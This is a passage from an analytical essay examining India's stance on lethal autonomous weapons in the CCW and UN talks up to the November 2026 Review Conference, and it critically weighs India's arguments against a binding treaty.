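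The resolution India voted for prohibited no weapon and had no legal force. It mentioned negotiation only as a future step, without a date, and left the expert group's mandate unchanged, so the elements could still end up in a political declaration. India itself drew attention to this by quoting the part of the mandate about not prejudging the instrument's nature. A government could vote for all of this and still think a treaty premature.

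India also abstained on the second paragraph of the preamble because it referred to international human rights law, which India considers outside the committee's remit. India (2025) also objected on substance that month when it explained its vote on a separate resolution about military AI. It stated that it "does not accept obligations" from human rights law in armed conflict, where it considers IHL the governing law.

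The United States moved in the opposite direction, supporting the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 but objecting to the one in 2025. By then, India was voting with the majority.

The resolution of October 2026 went further by calling on the CCW to begin negotiating. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) names the five states that voted against it (Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) but not the nine that abstained. India may therefore have voted in favour, abstained or missed the vote. A vote in favour would suggest that India no longer thought negotiations premature, whereas an abstention would fit what Ray said in 2024.

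### The report of September 2026

India could have blocked the expert group's final report but did not. The group adopted it by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference (United Nations, 2026).

The text went against India's proposals in one important respect. According to the UN's automatic transcript, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, stated shortly before the adoption that the group understood its characterisation of LAWS to depend on what a system "is capable of" doing, not on its intended purpose or primary function. He said the group had considered proposals based on purpose or function and had not adopted them. He did not name their sponsors, but India's test of whether a weapon is "designed for use against humans" is plainly a test of purpose.

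The change affects the weapons discussed above. In den Bosch distinguished between a specific group of targets picked out by military personnel, such as a particular formation, and a class of targets within which the system makes its own choice. A system that chooses within a class counts as a LAWS. The radar-hunting munition chooses this way, so it appears to fall inside the group's characterisation, though outside India's. The supervised drone may also fall inside the group's characterisation if it could complete an attack unaided.

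A weapon that fits the characterisation is not illegal for that reason. The other elements in the report apply to it, but they are not law. Türkiye stressed this when it agreed to join the consensus. Its delegate added that the characterisation did not prejudice future understandings, and that the references to human control and judgement did not require constant direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use. That is very close to India's reading of a year earlier. The chair invited further comments, and no delegation spoke against it.

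UNODA's (2026) list of documents for the 2026 sessions includes working papers from Egypt and Türkiye but none from India, and a search found no Indian statement on the final report. India accepted the report, but its reasons are unclear. It may have decided that its concerns were met elsewhere in the text, or that it could raise them again once the legal form was under discussion.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

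States next had to decide what to do with the elements. In October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee of the Review Conference, circulated a draft mandate. As Løvold reported, it provided for 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, and a draft protocol by the end. Seven countries from different regions had asked for a faster schedule, with 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027.

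The conference met from 16 to 20 November and ran into Saturday. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on a short timetable, according to a Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Countries pledged to hold further discussions and develop new rules within two years, but left the legal form undecided and, at Russia's insistence, omitted the word "negotiate". One diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that the effort to set rules had "run aground".

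A search found no record of what India said at the conference or which mandate it preferred, but the outcome fits the terms India has set out since 2024. The work stays in the CCW, decisions still require consensus, and India can take part for two more years without having to say whether it would accept a treaty.

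## Why does India resist a binding ban, and do its reasons hold?

Indian diplomats give five reasons for caution: existing law already covers these weapons, a treaty would be premature, autonomy may spare civilians, a ban would stigmatise useful technology, and only the CCW should make the rules. Analysts add India's rivalry with China and Pakistan, which the diplomats mention only indirectly. Most of these reasons are stronger against a ban on developing autonomous weapons than against negotiating a narrower treaty, especially in a forum where India could veto the result.

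### Is existing law enough?

India argues that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war, regulates what a weapon does and not the technology inside it. India therefore considers IHL a sufficient framework, according to *India's Normative Stance on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bharadwaj and Bhatt, 2024), an essay for the think tank Carnegie India. By 2025 India had softened this position and accepted new regulations, but only on the "use and effects" of a weapon.

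Bharadwaj and Bhatt illustrate the argument with lasers. The CCW's fourth protocol prohibits blinding laser weapons, yet armies still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. This partly supports India, because states outlawed one cruel use without outlawing the technology. But the protocol is a binding ban, and the CCW's parties would hardly have needed it if general law had been enough. It also restricts more than use, since it covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind and forbids their transfer to anyone. India (2024) told the CCW's annual meeting that it is party to all five protocols, so the ban binds India.

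The comparison also has a deeper problem. A rule can ban a weapon for causing blindness, but a shell that a soldier aims and a shell that picks its own target may do identical damage. They differ in who chose the target and whether anyone could foresee the choice. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objects to autonomous weapons on these grounds. Their users will probably not know who or what they will hit, or when and where, according to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Before an attack, a commander must judge whether the likely civilian harm is excessive, which requires a fair idea of what the weapon will strike. India's answer, that the human user always bears ultimate responsibility, does not solve this problem.

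One remedy is to limit a weapon's targets, its area and how long it operates. The chair's draft contained such limits in March 2025, but India wanted them applied only "where appropriate and feasible", as options among many others. India's *Statements/Interventions during the First Session of GGE on LAWS* (2025) records this request and an objection to any rules on design and development. India's delegates said that IHL concerns the effects of using weapons and not their development, "unless specifically constrained by legal instruments or treaties". That exception undermines most of the argument, because a new protocol would be such an instrument. India has already joined the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, which ban developing and possessing those weapons.

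Even defenders of existing law do not think its application is settled. The United States said in September 2026 that the expert group needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons. Brazil complained that the group's final report failed to restate IHL's existing prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Both statements are in the automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*).

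### Is a treaty premature?

India's best-known argument for waiting is that states should first agree on what they are regulating. According to Bharadwaj and Bhatt, India has cited its experience with a convention on international terrorism, which it proposed at the UN in 1996. States had still not adopted it in 2024 because they could not agree on a definition of terrorism.

The example shows that a dispute over definitions can sink a treaty. But India proposed that convention without an agreed definition, so it evidently did not think then that the definition had to come first. Negotiators often settle a treaty's scope last, once they know what obligations will follow from it.

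The argument has been much weaker since September 2026, because the expert group now has a characterisation that everyone, including India, accepted. At the preparatory meeting the following week, India's ambassador called the agreed elements a "strong and carefully balanced foundation" and wanted the Review Conference to endorse them. He also said that the technology was still evolving rapidly, and that India would support a mandate that gave the group enough time "to continue deliberations".

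The reason for delay has thus shifted from the missing definition to changing technology. This is a weaker reason, because military technology will always be changing. The group's chair said the characterisation was meant to remain useful for years. Real gaps remain, and France listed several, including legal reviews of modified weapons, testing, and how to put accountability into practice, but it was willing to negotiate anyway. Austria argued that another round of discussion would not resolve what the group had failed to resolve in its last week.

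Singapore made a better case for patience at the same meeting. It said that many states consider a binding treaty the "gold standard", but that a premature one would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out. That objection would hold however good the definition was. But it depends on a prediction that the United States, Russia, China and Israel would stay out, and India could make an effective treaty slightly more likely by saying on what terms it would join.

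India does support negotiating a binding treaty to prevent an arms race in outer space, and told the Conference on Disarmament in February that non-binding measures "cannot substitute" for one (India, 2026). Space technology is also changing quickly, and India noted in the same speech that it is dual-use. The Conference has not begun substantive negotiations for many years, so India risks little by supporting a treaty there. Still, it is hard to see why dual use and rapid change should rule out negotiations on autonomous weapons but not on space weapons.

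### Would autonomous weapons spare civilians?

In its 2025 working paper, India argued cautiously that new technologies "could potentially improve compliance" with IHL and that more precise targeting could reduce civilian deaths. It cited no trial, combat record or casualty count. Bharadwaj and Bhatt add that autonomy could avoid human error, but they also give no data.

Precision can mean hitting the aim point or choosing the right target. A munition may land within a metre of its aim point and still kill a farmer because its software mistook a tractor for a tank. The plentiful evidence that guided weapons hit their aim point therefore does not show that software chooses targets better than people do.

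Recent wars might eventually provide better evidence. Armies have used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). A useful study would compare civilian deaths in similar attacks with and without a person choosing the target. Armies have the records for this but little incentive to publish them. For now the claim is plausible in simple settings, such as shooting down missiles at sea, but unproven in towns.

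If some autonomous weapons turn out to spare civilians, only a full ban would give up that benefit. A two-tier treaty could permit those weapons if their users could show that they worked. In March 2025, however, India wanted the section on risk reduction, which covers testing, to read "states are encouraged to" instead of "should". This makes its position awkward, because a government that expects tests to vindicate these weapons has less reason to resist making the tests compulsory.

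### Stigma and the nuclear precedent

India's objection to stigma is mainly about research. Its delegates said in March 2025 that applying IHL obligations to design and development would "stall innovation and hamper R&D". In 2026 India added that avoiding stigma matters particularly for a developing country, which hopes to use the same technologies to fight poverty. According to the broadcaster NDTV, Ambassador Charanjeet Singh told a UN meeting in Geneva in June 2026 that rules on military AI must not entrench technological divides.

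Analysts trace this worry to nuclear weapons. MP-IDSA's *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, a brief from a New Delhi defence institute funded by India's defence ministry, describes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a discriminatory bargain. The treaty recognises as nuclear powers the five states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 and requires all other members to renounce the bomb. India refused to join. After it tested a device in 1974, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control sales of nuclear materials and equipment. India struggled to buy even civilian reactors until the group exempted it in 2008.

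Indian officials would understandably dread a repeat, but an autonomous weapons treaty would resemble the nuclear one only if it let some states keep weapons that it denied to others. The two-tier proposals classify weapons rather than countries. They might still favour rich armies in practice, because proving that a weapon complies could require expensive testing. But India's own proposal has a similar bias, since it would exempt supervised weapons "already in use" and so help the states that have them.

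MP-IDSA suggests that India joined the chemical and biological weapons conventions because they impose universal and verified bans. That is true of the chemical convention, but the biological convention has no inspectors or other verification system. India has therefore accepted at least one ban on developing weapons even though nobody can reliably check compliance and much of the research in the field is civilian.

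Staying out of a treaty would not protect India from export controls either. According to MP-IDSA, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Missile Technology Control Regime already cover parts of autonomous weapons, such as sensors, navigation equipment and drones. The supplier states in these groups can refuse a sale without a treaty on autonomous weapons. India now participates in Wassenaar and keeps its own control list. If India fears losing access to technology, it could ask for a treaty clause protecting civilian trade, the basic idea of which is already in the Guiding Principles.

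### China, Pakistan and the landmine comparison

In the September 2026 discussion, India's ambassador said only that states "inhabit different security realities". MP-IDSA is more direct, citing Pakistan's nuclear arsenal and China's work on "intelligentised" warfare, meaning the use of AI and autonomy throughout its forces. It concludes that India cannot risk falling behind or accepting rules that favour more advanced countries.

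The Carnegie Endowment adds that autonomous systems could watch for infiltrators along India's long borders in remote and difficult terrain. They can also keep working when an enemy jams communications, which may make a remotely piloted drone useless. Resistance to jamming is probably the strongest military reason for autonomy, and it applies to attack as well as surveillance.

Landmines are a comparable case, since India stays out of the 1997 ban but accepts the CCW protocol on mines. China and Pakistan have made the same choice. In November 2025 India told the First Committee that mines have a "legitimate defensive role", and that affordable alternatives would make it easier to eliminate them. It praised the CCW protocol for taking account of states with long borders, and said it was observing a moratorium on exporting mines.

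India's caution about disarming alone is reasonable. Several European countries that once thought they could do without landmines have recently withdrawn from the ban on them because of Russian threats, as Le Poidevin reported. A government with a hostile neighbour may well abandon such a promise when it feels threatened.

But the mines protocol also shows that India can accept binding limits on a weapon it wants to keep, if those limits bind its rivals too. A protocol on autonomous weapons could work the same way. Pakistan, unlike India, supports a ban and belongs to the group of over 40 states for which Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a paper to the CCW that November. According to Stop Killer Robots, some members of this group have declared a military interest in autonomous weapons. Pakistan's motives may be partly tactical, since it has the smaller economy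 and would gain from slowing India down. Even so, India could test Pakistan's sincerity by negotiating.

China is a harder problem, because the only ban it proposes is so narrow that it might not cover any weapon it plans to build. India would be right to reject a treaty that restrained India but not China. It could still negotiate, though, because a single objection is enough to block a text in the CCW. Negotiating would expose India to some diplomatic pressure but could not bind it.

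### What India is building

There is little public information about India's programmes. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment called autonomous weapons a crucial military priority for India and named two systems that its defence industry already had: a countermeasure dispenser, which releases decoys against incoming missiles, and an "intelligent" system for towing artillery guns. It also described India sending an uncrewed SeaGuardian aircraft to assess a hijacked ship in the Arabian Sea. None of the three is a machine that chooses people to kill. They show an interest in autonomy but are weak evidence of how close India is to fielding LAWS.

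In 2017, an Indian analyst found little discussion of lethal autonomous weapons (LAWS) inside the government. Officials were discussing them by January 2025, when the defence and foreign ministries held a three-day seminar in New Delhi. The programme, in MP-IDSA's *India's Approach to AI in the Military Domain* (2025), includes a panel on India's capability in emerging technology and LAWS, and the third day was a restricted session.

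India has also developed a framework for its armed forces, Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence. MP-IDSA credits it to the Defence Research and Development Organisation, the state body that develops much of India's military technology, and describes it as a way to assess defence AI projects by risk. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. India presented the framework at a side event in Geneva in June 2026 and offered it as a model for wider discussions.

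The framework seems a sensible way to examine software, but none of its five principles concerns when a person must approve an attack. India affirms human judgement separately, and says that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. It evaluates its own systems for reliability and transparency, yet in March 2025 it wanted the international text only to encourage "traceability" and "explainability", the ability to reconstruct and explain what a system did. India would say that each state should implement such principles itself, but India and its neighbours then have to trust each other's claims about the results.

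### Does India exploit the consensus rule?

India defends the CCW as a forum that brings the major military powers together with other states. When India abstained on the 2024 General Assembly resolution, it said the expert group was already addressing "the full range of challenges and concerns". Singh warned in June 2026 that parallel processes could produce competing sets of rules. The Carnegie Endowment adds that the CCW's meetings have more technical, military and legal expertise than the Assembly's, and that rules made without the main military powers may achieve little.

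Critics think the forum appeals to some governments because it cannot act. Human Rights Watch, Stop Killer Robots and Article 36 have accused states that are developing autonomous weapons of using the consensus rule to stall a treaty. Bharadwaj and Bhatt, who report the accusation, do not say which states the groups meant, but India fits the description. Magnus Løvold of the Lex International Fund, a civil society group, similarly told Reuters that the draft deal at the Review Conference of November 2026 looked designed to keep the talks "trapped in the dysfunctional consensus process for years to come".

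There is little evidence that India itself has used the veto. The Straits Times described Russia repeatedly taking the floor to object at the Review Conference, but did not mention India. Løvold criticised the proposal rather than any one country.

But India has worked to weaken the text. In March 2025 it asked to delete "human control" throughout and keep only "human judgement", arguing that the group had not agreed on control and that software could also exercise it. It also asked to remove "by a human user" from one of the proposed limits. These are ordinary negotiating requests, and India did not get everything it wanted. But when decisions require consensus, a determined minority can often get softer wording in exchange for its agreement. Austria said that a few delegations, which it did not name, had brought fundamental changes to the 2026 text at the last minute.

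Critics can fairly say that India has defended the rule that lets other states block a treaty, and that in 2023 it voted against opening a second route through the Assembly. They overstate the case if they mean that India has blocked a treaty itself.

India's support for a political declaration also has limits. The Carnegie Endowment notes that India did not join the US-led declaration on military AI or endorse the call to action from the 2023 summit on responsible military AI in The Hague. These decisions fit its dislike of parallel forums, but they also mean that India has twice passed up the kind of non-binding commitment it recommends.

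### The disagreement among Indian analysts

MP-IDSA broadly defends the government. Its May 2025 brief urged India to use the remaining expert meetings to push for a UN-backed political declaration based on the Guiding Principles. It warned that the General Assembly might otherwise produce a treaty without the main military powers, leaving India to choose between having no say in the rules and accepting limits on its technology. The brief suggested that more detailed regulation could follow in the CCW once states understood the technology better. MP-IDSA also wants Indian prototypes to keep a human in the loop, which is stricter than anything India has proposed for other countries.

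The Carnegie Endowment offers the best precedent for this sequence. The General Assembly adopted a declaration of legal principles for outer space in 1963, and a binding treaty followed in 1967, so a declaration can evidently prepare the way for a treaty. But the Guiding Principles date from 2019, and seven years later states have still not agreed even to negotiate a treaty.

The Takshashila Institution, an independent think tank in Bengaluru, is more critical. Its earlier *Revisiting Arms Control Paradigms* used a fairly conventional working definition of LAWS, covering systems that find and attack targets without direct human intervention or final authorisation. *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS*, which it published in November 2025, argues that governments define LAWS as fully autonomous so that any weapon with a human supervisor escapes the rules. It says India should instead count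 supervised weapons as LAWS and make human control a condition for using them.

Takshashila's position directly challenges India's working paper, which excludes weapons with a human on the loop from the framework. Takshashila seems right on this point, since a supervisor may have too little time to intervene.

Takshashila would sort weapons by risk. It classes fully autonomous lethal weapons, fully autonomous nuclear weapons and systems that keep learning after deployment as "unacceptable", swarms as high risk, and semi-autonomous weapons as medium risk. It wants limits on where and for how long a weapon operates. It would also ban autonomous attacks by weapons that can loiter for long periods, which would forbid using a Harpy in the way its manufacturer advertises.

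Takshashila still considers an outright ban unlikely, because AI has so many civilian uses and armies expect so much from it. It does not fully explain how this fits with calling a whole class of weapons unacceptable. It proposes building norms first and having India advocate a binding treaty once other countries have widely adopted them. MP-IDSA also leaves room for firmer rules later, so the two institutes disagree mainly about what India should do now. Takshashila wants India to give up its "current ambiguity" and propose strict limits of its own, whereas MP-IDSA thinks India most needs to protect its flexibility.
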